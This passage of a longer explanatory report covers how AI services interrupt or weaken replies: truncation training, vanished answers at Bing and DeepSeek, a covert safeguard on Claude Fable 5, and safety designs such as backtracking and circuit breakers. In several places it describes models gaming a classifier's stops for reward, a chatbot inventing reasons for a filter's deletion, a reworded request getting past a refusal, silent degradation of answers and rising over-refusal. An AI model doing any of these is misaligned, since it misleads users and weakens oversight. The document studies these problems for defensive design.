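Later tests gave mixed results. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that leaving cut replies out of training helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but that training went better with them included at 32,000. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports a clear benefit from leaving them out at 8,000 tokens and little at 20,000. Many of the replies cut at 20,000 were repeating themselves or could not end, so leaving them out protected less good reasoning.

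Leaving cut-off replies out of training also removes a useful correction. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that leaving them out increased the share of replies that ran out of room, possibly because many were repetitive, and that its developers went back to penalising them. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), penalising cut-off replies saved tokens and preserved the model's ability to improve in later stages of training.

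Zavidnyi and colleagues tested what happens when a model trained with a limit gets more room afterwards. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, treated cut replies in different ways, and measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME:

| Treatment of cut replies in training | 8,000 tokens allowed | 64,000 tokens allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Count as failures | 50.4% | 56.5% |
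| Left out | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Count as failures, with a gradual length penalty | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Forced to answer, then scored | 7.0% | 77.2% |

Counting replies that were cut off as failures made the model far better within the limit and much worse beyond it. The researchers call this budget internalization, because the limit becomes part of the model's behaviour. Leaving those replies out instead recovered only about three of the 22 points lost at 64,000 tokens. The model still earned rewards only for correct answers that fitted within the limit.

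Forcing an answer during training preserved almost all the long-form ability but gave no improvement at 8,000 tokens. This is probably partly because the researchers didn't force an answer in the test, so a model that had learned to rely on one scored nothing when it ran out of tokens. AnytimeReasoner and Elastic Reasoning both force an answer in use as well as in training.

Training on short traces is not harmful in itself. Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained the model on its own correct solutions of under 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy with 64,000 tokens rose to 83.0% when those solutions had ended naturally, but fell to 40.4% when the researchers had produced them by cutting longer traces to that length and forcing the right answer.

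The shorter replies carried over from mathematics to other subjects, where they reduced accuracy less. After training with an 8,000-token limit, the model's average reply on LiveCodeBench fell from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000, and its accuracy dropped by only one point when it was allowed 64,000 tokens.

### Practising the cut

NVIDIA uses a simpler method in its Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how developers took some training examples, abruptly cut the reasoning to between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and kept the original final answer. By imitating these examples, the model learned to go from unfinished reasoning to a proper answer.

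Before this training, the model wrote longer answers to make up for lost reasoning, and after early cuts it often repeated the end-of-reasoning marker. Both problems disappeared with the training. The software also waits up to 500 tokens for a line break before it ends the reasoning.

NVIDIA has kept the method in later models. It cut 3% of the reasoning traces for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it added a short training stage on the model's own replies and cut 12% of the traces at random lengths. The imitation experiment by Zavidnyi and colleagues trained only on cut traces, so its heavy losses may not occur when so few traces are cut.

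Training methods differ in whether they also teach the model to write the end-of-reasoning marker. AnytimeReasoner excludes the inserted marker from the loss, so the model learns to respond to a cut but not to write the marker itself. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes cutting overlong traces at 20,000 tokens and training the model only on the markers that end the reasoning and the reply, so that it would learn to stop by itself.

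### From length limits to safety stops

AnytimeReasoner fixes the probabilities P₁ to Pₘ in advance, regardless of what the model writes, so the model can increase its reward only by making its unfinished reasoning, or the answers it draws from that reasoning, more useful. If a safety classifier decided when to stop, each probability would depend on the text. The model could then also increase its reward by delaying or avoiding the stop, as in training on a classifier's verdicts.

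Random limits also spread the cuts evenly over all kinds of content. In the administrator's reply, a random cut is as likely to fall in the password calculation as in the passage about a stolen file, whereas the classifier reacts to the stolen file. A model trained with random limits might learn to state early that eight letters are too few, which would help after either kind of cut. But if the explanation needs the stolen file, the classifier may stop the reply at that passage, wherever it appears.

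These methods also let the model answer after the cut, which a safety stop usually doesn't. None of them rewards the model for leaving a usable half-written answer, so none would teach it to put the commands that lock and unlock the accounts next to each other. Xu and colleagues warn that some dialogue mixes reasoning and answering too closely to separate the two.

The training is more likely to transfer when a classifier stops only the hidden reasoning and the service then prompts the model for a short, safe answer. A model trained on such interruptions should include less of the stopped reasoning in its reply. But NVIDIA's tests measured the length and format of the answers, and a short, well-formed answer can still be harmful.

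Some work from 2026 comes closer to the interruptions that services impose. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) extends the tests beyond mathematics to trip planning, where the model must produce an itinerary from unfinished reasoning. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) describes interruptions that depend on content. The model receives outside feedback to stop once its reasoning has reached the answer, or to improve reasoning that is incomplete. Unlike in a safety stop, the model receives an explanation and can respond to it.

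Tests of interrupted conversations are also becoming more realistic. In an example from *IHBench* (2026), a voice assistant is explaining which documents an insurance claim needs when the user interrupts to correct an address. The assistant has to accept the correction, avoid repeating what the user has already heard, and return to the right step. *When Users Change Their Mind* applies a similar test to agents on websites. Both only test models, but their scores could be used as a reward for training models to recover well.

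None of these projects trains a model on stops from a safety classifier. To do so without teaching the model to evade the classifier, a developer could cut harmless replies where the classifier raises false alarms, then reward the model for how useful the fragment is or how well a second model finishes it. The cut points would have to stay fixed during training, because otherwise the model could again increase its reward by changing where it is cut off.

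## How do people experience a reply that stops or disappears?

However well a model copes with a cut, the user knows only what the application puts on the screen. The administrator who asked about staff passwords could see any of the following:

| What the service does | What the administrator sees | What they can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the text without a notice | A script that breaks off at "an attacker" | Something went wrong, perhaps a lost connection |
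| Erases the text and shows a stock message | The script for two seconds, then an apology | Something about the answer was unacceptable |
| Keeps the text and adds a notice | The unfinished script and a line about a safety check | The reply is incomplete, and roughly why |
| Changes or weakens the model silently | A complete reply, perhaps a worse one | Nothing |
| Changes the model and labels the reply | A complete reply with the second model's name | A different model wrote some or all of it |

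What people see affects what they do next. Someone who suspects a lost connection will probably send the same request again, which is likely to cause another stop. Someone who knows that a weaker model took over has a reason to check its work.

### How people rate refusals

There is little direct evidence on how people react to interrupted replies, but experiments on complete refusals give some guidance. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated eight replies each, or 3,840 in all. Each participant used four simulated chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy.

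Every question came with a motive for the participant to imagine. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to rework the jokes to offend people. Participants then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration. The replies followed five strategies:

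- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offers information on a safer, related topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information without details that anyone could act on
- a full answer

People liked full answers best, even when they imagined a harmful motive. Flat refusals lowered ratings the most. Partial compliance lowered positive ratings, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested a safer topic fell in between, and giving a reason helped most with transparency.

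The imagined motive made almost no difference overall. The best predictor of a rating was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations. But participants reported both the rating and the match just after reading the reply, so those who disliked it may have been more likely to call it unexpected. Zheng and colleagues also couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles.

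These ratings may not reflect a drawback of partial compliance, which by definition means giving a deliberately vague or incomplete reply without telling the user that something was withheld. The participants had no real use for the answers, so they had little reason to notice what was missing. An administrator who needed those details would discover the omission only later. The results therefore support giving general information more strongly than they support not telling users that details were left out.

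None of the replies in the study broke off partway, and its results could suggest either a good or a bad reaction to a mid-reply stop. A cut can leave useful general information on the screen, as partial compliance does; the administrator, for instance, received a correct calculation and part of a script. But a reply that has begun also leads the reader to expect the rest, and Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which disappointed expectations affected people's judgements more than fulfilled ones. A cut without a notice also comes with no reason, like a flat refusal, and people might well rate it just as badly, though this experiment can't confirm that.

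### Who gets the blame

The wording of a refusal also suggests whose fault it is. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by whether they gave no reason, cited something the model couldn't do, cited the company's rules, or described the request as wrong. Most models relied on the last kind, which puts the responsibility on the user.

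In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the researchers received only an error, which they describe as "in some ways a maximally bare refusal". They measured wording, not readers' reactions, but they cite earlier work in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than refusals that gave information or suggested something else.

A moral reason may suit clearly harmful requests, as all 200 were meant to be. But classifiers also stop harmless replies, and calling the administrator's request unethical would be insulting and wrong. A notice that an automatic check stopped the reply under the service's rules would be accurate even if the check was mistaken.

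### Answers that vanished at Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a Bing chatbot that showed its replies as it wrote them. In the New York Times column *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) published the transcript of a two-hour conversation in which three of the chatbot's answers disappeared from the screen.

Roose had asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the side of themselves that people repress. When he asked what destructive acts it might imagine, it wrote a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. The list then vanished, and a message replaced it: "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic."

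Roose knew from the deletion that there was something to ask for, and he asked to see the deleted answer. The chatbot refused, citing its rules. After he reworded the question once, as a pure hypothetical, the chatbot wrote a similar list, again including hacking and misinformation, and this list stayed on the screen.

The other two deleted answers mentioned making a deadly virus, stealing nuclear codes and persuading bank employees to hand over customer data. Roose read enough of each to summarise it, so newspaper readers learned roughly what the filter had removed.

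The chatbot gave a different account of each deletion. After the first, it cited its rules. After the second, it told Roose that it had stopped because it "felt uncomfortable". After the third, it wrote that it didn't know which line had triggered the "safety override" and that the override was hidden from it.

The last account is the most plausible. Roose concluded that a Microsoft filter had removed the text, and a language model has no information about a separate filter's decision unless the application supplies it. The model can still write a fluent answer to "why did you stop?", so the user may get an invented reason. Roose's own notes show how easily people can confuse the filter with the model, since one note describes a safety override being triggered and another says Bing stopped itself.

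Microsoft's messages could be just as misleading when a chat ended before any answer appeared. In a 2023 test published by the South China Morning Post, a reporter clicked on a question Bing had suggested, about how it felt to be a search engine, and Bing replied, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." Users can't tell from a message worded as a personal preference that a rule ended the chat, or which rule it was.

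### Answers that vanished at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot, made in China, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store in January 2025. Users and journalists soon found that it would start answering questions about Chinese politics and then delete its text. According to Fortune (2025), the chatbot responded to a question about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square with text about the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope."

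DeepSeek's app told the German broadcaster DW that Taiwan has its own government and military but that few countries recognise it as a state. The app deleted this answer within seconds and suggested talking about something else. The same month, Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) found that the app refused some questions, erased its answers to others, and answered differently depending on the language.

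People who saw a reply disappear concluded that it had been censored. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a user's screen recording of a vanishing answer and interprets the disappearance as a sloppy attempt to follow Chinese censorship rules. That interpretation fits China's 2023 measures, which require providers to stop generating illegal content and remove it.

Erasing an answer is stronger evidence of censorship than refusing at the start. A user who gets an immediate refusal might think the model doesn't have the information. When the answer appears first, the user knows the model can produce it, and that "beyond my current scope" isn't the real reason for removing it.

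Visible deletions also help outsiders study a filter. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes how a group asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labour rights. The group first noticed text vanishing in the middle of a sentence, and later concluded that the filter blocks certain meanings, however they are worded.

Bing's filter removed fantasies about viruses and nuclear codes, and DeepSeek's removed political history, but the messages that replaced them were almost interchangeable. Because such messages could apply to any subject, users have to guess from their own question why the reply was removed. Someone who asked a harmless question about an election and saw the reply disappear might reasonably suspect political bias, even if the cause was a false alarm.

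Most of these accounts come from people who were testing the chatbots' limits. They show that text vanished and how some people interpreted it, but not how often this happens or how most users react.

### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

A safeguard can also weaken a reply without interrupting it. When Anthropic announced the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised to tell users whenever a safeguard passed their request to Claude Opus 4.8. The announcement listed safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities into a competing one.

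It didn't mention the restriction on developing advanced language models, which applied to work such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic disclosed that safeguard only in the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert quotes the original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

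Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company might change the prompt, adjust the model's internal activations as it wrote, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. These methods can affect coherence as well as quality. The card records that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic treated as a sign of possible distress. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

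According to the original card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the safeguard would weaken at least 30% of their answers. The share would be smaller if they sent more traffic than average, but the safeguard could still interfere frequently with a few customers' requests.

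Protests began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that open-source developers, policy experts and former Anthropic employees objected mainly to the secrecy and to the restriction itself.

Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier to send these requests to a weaker model. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, also objected to Anthropic weakening help with machine-learning research "without telling the user".

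Other critics objected to the restriction whether or not users could see it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restriction would hold back research on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because faster progress could help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards.

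Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within two days. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. This was almost exactly what Lambert had asked for, although he later wrote that it didn't fully repair the broken trust. The change didn't address objections to the restriction itself. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals.

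### Why a visible safeguard may stop more harmless work

In an explanation that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let the company launch quickly with "very few false positives". Anthropic called choosing the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff".

The argument about probing makes sense, because an attacker can see from each visible stop that an attempt has failed and keep rewording the request until a version gets through. Suppose each rewording has an independent 10% chance of passing the classifier. After 20 attempts, the attacker has an 88% chance of at least one success. To keep that chance to 10%, the classifier could let through only about 0.5% of attempts, and a classifier that strict will usually stop more harmless requests too.

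When a safeguard is hidden, attackers aren't told which of their attempts have worked. But a skilled developer can often judge an answer by running the code or comparing the answer with another model's, so secrecy would probably do less to slow the most capable attackers than to confuse ordinary users.

It also makes honest users doubt answers that the safeguard did not alter. Suppose an engineer gets a poor answer 5% of the time for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard spoils another 1%. One in six poor answers is then deliberate, and the engineer can't tell which. They may waste hours looking for a mistake in their own question, or stop trusting the model for this kind of work.

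Anthropic warned of more false alarms but gave no error rate for either version. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, described Fable 5's safeguards in general as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Anthropic's current help page lists this classifier, along with those for biology and distillation, among the categories with the lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026. This suggests that making the safeguard visible didn't require an especially inaccurate classifier, but the ranking doesn't show how many harmless requests the classifier stops.

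Anthropic charges for refusals in these three categories, even when the classifier acts before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Charging makes repeated probing more expensive, but some customers also pay for false alarms.

### What a stop notice should contain

The vanished answers at Bing and DeepSeek suggest that a notice should give the real cause. Users who have just watched the system discuss a topic can easily tell that a message such as "I don't know how to discuss this topic" is false. For the administrator, a better notice might read: "An automatic safety check stopped this reply before it was finished. The check may have made a mistake. Do not run the unfinished code."

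The application can't detect that this script would lock out the whole staff, but it can detect a block of code and include the warning. If it leaves the text on the screen, the notice should appear where the text breaks off, so that the administrator doesn't mistake the fragment for a complete answer.

A notice also has to help users decide what to do next. Claude's apps tell the user that the model has changed and label the reply with the model that answered. If users turn off automatic switching, the chat pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. They can also report a mistaken block, which gives Anthropic examples for correcting the classifier. When a file or search result might have caused the block, the notice should mention that, because rewording the question won't help.

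The model needs some of the same information. If the application removes the stopped text from the conversation, it could leave a short, neutral record that a safety check ended the previous reply. The model could then use that record to answer "why did you stop?" instead of making up a reason, which Bing's chatbot seems to have done.

The hardest choice is how specific to be about the cause. Roose wanted to know which line had triggered the filter. Identifying the line would help the administrator rephrase the request, but it would also show an attacker exactly what to change. Anthropic gives developers a broad category instead. The administrator could probably guess from the word "cybersecurity" that the stolen password file was the problem, and ask how long a safe password should be. An attacker could make the same guess, but wouldn't learn which words to avoid.

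## When is stopping mid-reply better than waiting, correcting or finishing?

Instead of stopping a reply, a service can wait for more text, have the generator correct itself, or train the generator to give an answer that doesn't need stopping. The best choice depends on how likely the reply is to be harmful, how much harm a stop would prevent, and how bad a mistaken stop would be.

### Weighing a stop

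Let p be the probability that the rest of the reply is harmful, H the harm the unsent text would then do, and C the cost of stopping a harmless reply. Letting the reply run has an expected cost of pH. If stopping a harmful reply costs nothing, stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Stopping is therefore better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

Only the ratio of H to C matters, so C can be set to 1. If the reply might give real help with a weapon, H could be 10,000, which makes the threshold 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The service should then stop even a reply that is almost certainly harmless, if the probability of harm exceeds that threshold. If the worst outcome is a crude joke, H might be 2, and the service should stop only when the probability of harm exceeds about 33%.

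These values are invented, but they show why the same score can justify a stop on one subject and not on another. In the earlier example of a million replies, about one in twelve stopped replies was harmful, so p was about 8%. Those stops were worthwhile on average only if H was more than about 11 times C.

C and H both change as the reply goes on. Stopping the administrator's script after it has locked every account is much worse than stopping it in the first sentence. If stopping that late raises C to 50, the threshold becomes 0.5% when H is 10,000 and 96% when H is 2.

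H usually falls as a reply goes on, because stopping can't prevent harm from text the reader already has. A reply that reveals someone's home address does nearly all its damage in one line, so stopping just after that line achieves very little. If H is 100 before the line and 0.1 after it, the threshold rises from 1% to 91%. Long instructions are different, because the earlier steps may be unusable without the last ones.

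The rule compares stopping now with letting the whole reply run, but the service can also wait for one more sentence before deciding. Suppose that sentence would show for certain whether the reply is harmful, and would itself do harm h if the reply is harmful. The expected harm from waiting is then ph, and stopping now is better only if p exceeds C / (C + h). If C is 1 and h is 10, the threshold is about 9%, even if the complete reply could do harm of 10,000. If the service hides the sentence until a classifier has checked it, h is zero and waiting only delays the reply.

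### Waiting for a sentence or for the whole reply

That is the main argument for holding text back by a sentence, as Yu and colleagues do with SentGuard. At 65 tokens a second, a 25-token sentence takes about 0.4 seconds to write, so the reader barely notices the delay. On five test sets, SentGuard processed between 4.7% and 26.7% of a harmful reply's tokens before flagging it. The percentages differ mostly because the replies differ in length. Together with the number of tokens saved, they imply that SentGuard typically processed only 16 to 23 tokens. The request may partly explain such early stops, as it did in the tests of HaloGuard 2.0.

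The main weakness is that a one-sentence delay may be too short. If the harm becomes clear only in the third sentence, the first two are already on the screen. A false alarm also leaves the reader with an incomplete reply. Delaying the administrator's reply by one sentence would have hidden the words "an attacker" but not the command that locked the accounts.

Checking the whole reply before showing any of it avoids fragments. The classifier could then base its decision on the full reply to the administrator, which explains a risk and unlocks the accounts at the end. If it blocked the reply anyway, the administrator would have no half-finished script to run, so the mistake would do less harm.

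But everyone waits for this check, including people whose replies are harmless. A 400-token reply takes about six seconds to generate, and a 4,000-token reply about a minute. In SentGuard's simulation, the final check took 36 milliseconds, so almost all of the wait comes from hiding the text while the model writes it.

Suppose waiting for a full check is one-hundredth as bad for a user as a needless stop. Over a million replies, the waiting is as bad as 10,000 needless stops. The streaming classifier in the earlier example stopped 9,990 harmless replies, so a full check that eliminated every false alarm would prevent only about as much annoyance as it caused. It would be worth the wait if it also prevented serious harm that the streaming service would have let through.

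### Advising the generator

A guard can also advise the generator and let it finish. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a small model called GuardAdvisor labels the user's request harmful or harmless and explains why. If it labels the request harmful, the software puts the explanation in front of the request and passes both to the generator to answer.

In the administrator's case, the advice might be to explain why a stolen password file is dangerous without supplying tools for attacking one. The generator could then finish the calculation and the script. A false alarm would require a second attempt and might remove some detail, but it wouldn't remove the whole answer.

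GuardAdvisor correctly judged 95.1% of harmless requests and 86.0% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, correctly judged 96.1% of harmful requests but only 57.1% of harmless ones. The advice increased the average response time by 2% to 10%, depending on the generator and on whether 0.1% or 10% of the requests were harmful.

Huang and colleagues also propose running the guard and the generator at the same time. If the guard finds a problem, the software stops the reply partway through and restarts it with the guard's advice, so the user still gets a complete answer. A service that had already shown the first attempt would have to remove it or explain why a second reply was starting.

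The method depends on the generator following the advice. Someone who has tricked the generator into ignoring its rules may be able to make it ignore the advice too. The guard also reads only the request, so it can't catch a harmful reply to a harmless request.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, a judge preferred the advised reply 63% of the time on requests with typos and other noise, and 69% on requests that tested honesty about the model's limits. These tests did not measure harm, so the only evidence that advice makes replies to harmful or sensitive requests safer and more useful is a set of examples. Poor advice can also make replies worse. When GPT-4o gave the advice on noisy requests, the judge preferred the original reply 59% of the time.

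### Models that take back what they wrote

Models can also be trained to detect their own mistakes. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a reset marker after a harmful beginning and then start again. The software discards everything before the marker, so the user receives only the second attempt.

In the first of two training stages, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a harmful reply and trained it to continue with the marker and a safe reply. In the second, they used preference training to favour restarts after harmful beginnings and discourage them after harmless ones. The second stage was essential, because after the first alone, Llama-3-8B restarted on only 0.2% of the safety test's 1,033 requests, compared with 49.9% after both.

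The share of unsafe replies fell from about 5% with the ordinary model to 1.5%. Because so few replies had been unsafe to begin with, many of the restarts probably discarded harmless text, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these false alarms. On the safety test, users would have waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system's useful output fell by 12%. Making the marker slightly less likely removed most of this delay and loss of output at a similar level of safety. On ordinary requests, the models almost never restarted.

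A false restart does much less harm than a false stop, because the user still gets a complete reply. But the marker can come at any point, so a streaming service has to either hide the whole reply until it is finished or accept that text already shown may vanish.

Starting again is also wasteful when only one sentence is at fault. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) notes that the model may already have written pages, and proposes going back only as far as necessary and replacing the faulty passage. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) made this faster in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*. Their model names the type of violation, gives the number of tokens to delete and carries on writing. The software needs a small buffer to delete the passage before the user sees it. At 65 tokens a second, a 50-token buffer delays the text by about 0.8 seconds.

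During training, another language model judged each reply and assigned these rewards:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply and deleted nothing | +1 |
| Left harmful text in the reply | −1 |
| Deleted harmful text and replaced it well | +1 |
| Deleted harmful text and replaced it badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |

The rewards imply a threshold of the kind described above. Deleting harmless text lowers the reward by 1.5 (C), and deleting harmful text raises it by 2 (H) if the replacement is good. The model therefore does best to delete a passage when it is more than 43% likely to be harmful. That threshold might suit insults, where either mistake is minor, but it is far too high for help with weapons.

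The rewards also do little to discourage harmful text in the first place, since a good correction gets the same reward as a clean reply. This fits one of the researchers' tests, in which the trained model answered a set of harmful requests with harmful replies 1% of the time. When they prevented it from deleting anything, the rate rose to 18%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. A service that showed each token immediately would therefore expose much of the text that the model later deleted.

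Across five models, Sel and colleagues report harmful replies to 1–2% of these requests, compared with 24–28% for the ordinary versions. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points, but such tests can miss a decline in writing quality. The 2025 method's developers had reported no decline on mathematics tests. Yet when Sel and colleagues trained a model on data made with that method, a judge preferred an ordinary model's chat replies 72% of the time. With the new data, which inserts harmful passages into good answers that the model itself had written, the judge chose each model's replies almost equally often.

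### Disrupting the model's internal states

Circuit breakers act on the generator's internal activations while it is writing. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used two losses in training. On harmful text, the first penalises the model when its activations resemble those of the original model:

max(0, cosine similarity of the old and new activations)

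Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original ones. As a result, when the trained model starts writing something harmful, its internal state changes and it can't continue sensibly.

This adds no delay and needs no separate classifier. Llama-3-8B's average rate of harmful replies across several kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and its scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. But refusals on WildChat, the collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

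The researchers also tested probes that halted the reply and substituted a refusal, set to make about as many mistakes on WildChat as the circuit breakers did. On five kinds of test with Llama, 6.8% of harmful requests succeeded against the better probe and 3.1% against the circuit breakers. The probe was less effective but left the user with a readable message. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so it might do worse against people who tried to evade it.

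Later tests were less favourable. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted circuit breakers to attacks spread over several messages. The success rate of one such attack on Llama-3-8B fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, but refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests, rose from 8% to 36%. Sensitive but harmless questions, such as what damage methamphetamine does to the body, produced activations close to those produced by harmful questions.

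Lu and colleagues therefore added a third loss that pushes these two groups apart. It kept the attack's success rate at 16.5% and brought refusals on OR-Bench back to 8%. On another set of harmless requests, refusals fell from 52% to 29%, still about twice the original 14%.

Sel and colleagues report that models with circuit breakers write incoherent text when the breakers activate. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) states that the method corrupts generated text by design, and that tests asking only for a single letter don't reveal this. Garbled text may keep dangerous instructions from an attacker, but after a false alarm it is worse than a clean stop because neither the user nor the application receives an explanation.

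Nonsense can also distort safety tests. *Centered Ablation* (2026) studied a different way of altering a model's activations, which sometimes made its replies incoherent. One automatic judge rated 1.7% of 120 incoherent replies as harmful, while another rated 98.3% of the same replies as harmful. Depending on the judge, the method could therefore look like a nearly perfect defence or an almost complete failure. Multiple-choice tests can also miss changes in written answers. In one small model, a change that barely affected its multiple-choice score altered 88% of its ordinary written answers. This is less of a concern for the original circuit-breaker tests, which included a written test on which Llama's score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10.

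Interfering only when there is a sign of harm reduces these side effects. In *REACT* (2026), adjusting the activations on every request raised refusals of ordinary requests from 5.3% to 10.7% and lowered a usefulness score from 92.0 to 87.4. Results stayed near the original level when a classifier decided which requests needed the adjustment. The classifier also has a threshold, which the researchers warn may need resetting for other languages and groups of users.

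### A limited but complete answer

OpenAI's safe-completion training is meant to make stopping mid-reply unnecessary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used it for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then answer fully or refuse. Safe-completion training applies the safety test to the answer instead, and rewards the model for helping as much as it safely can.

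The older approach made the result depend heavily on wording. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the details when asked the first version, and suggested professional standards, manufacturers' data and a circuit template without numbers.

In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In the second, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and earns

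reward = h × s

A full answer with dangerous instructions might have h = 1 and s = 0, and would earn 0. A refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1, and a safe general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. But a reply that breaks the rules slightly, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, would earn 0.72. The formula rules out serious violations but can reward minor ones that make the answer more useful.

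OpenAI used about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in this part of their training. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad purposes. On malicious requests, it made the safe replies more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale, mostly because the model offered warnings and alternatives where the other model just refused. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests for help with crime. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, as one would expect from the reward formula.

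People who didn't know which model wrote each reply also compared replies to 2,000 requests. They judged 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, and 87% of those from the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the other in 30%. GPT-5 also did better than o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The remaining failures were less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The training lowers both p and H in the stopping rule, so a stop prevents less harm on average.

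For the administrator, a safe completion could compare the two kinds of attack, explain that eight letters are too few and include the whole script. But the generator alone decides what to include, and nothing catches its mistakes. In the controlled comparison, reviewers still judged about one in ten replies unsafe. A model that is too cautious may also leave out something important without telling the user, who can easily miss the omission because the answer looks complete.

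Refusals can become more useful in a similar way. Li and colleagues found that refusals from 16 models made up for the lost answer mainly by offering or providing safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's activations so that it still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive suggestions.

### The designs side by side

The table assumes that each design works as its developers intended and that a service using restarts or deletions hides the text until it is final.

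| Design | Added delay | Harmful text the user may see | What the user receives after an intervention | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop while streaming | None | Everything before the stop | A fragment | Most of the answer, and possibly a harmful half-finished script |
| Hold back one sentence | Usually under a second | Sentences that the classifier passed by mistake | Complete sentences but an incomplete answer | Most of the answer |
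| Check the whole reply | The full generation time | None, unless the check misses it | A notice | The whole answer, after a wait |
| Advise the generator | 2–10% on average | Whatever it writes despite the advice | A complete, more cautious answer | A second attempt and perhaps some detail |
| Restart the reply | Until the reply is finished | None, unless the model misses it | A complete new answer | Discarded work and a longer wait |
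| Delete one passage | The length of the buffer | Harmful text that the model fails to delete | A complete answer with one passage replaced | A needless rewrite |
| Circuit breaker | None | The text before the disruption | A refusal or garbled text | Most of the answer, often without an explanation |
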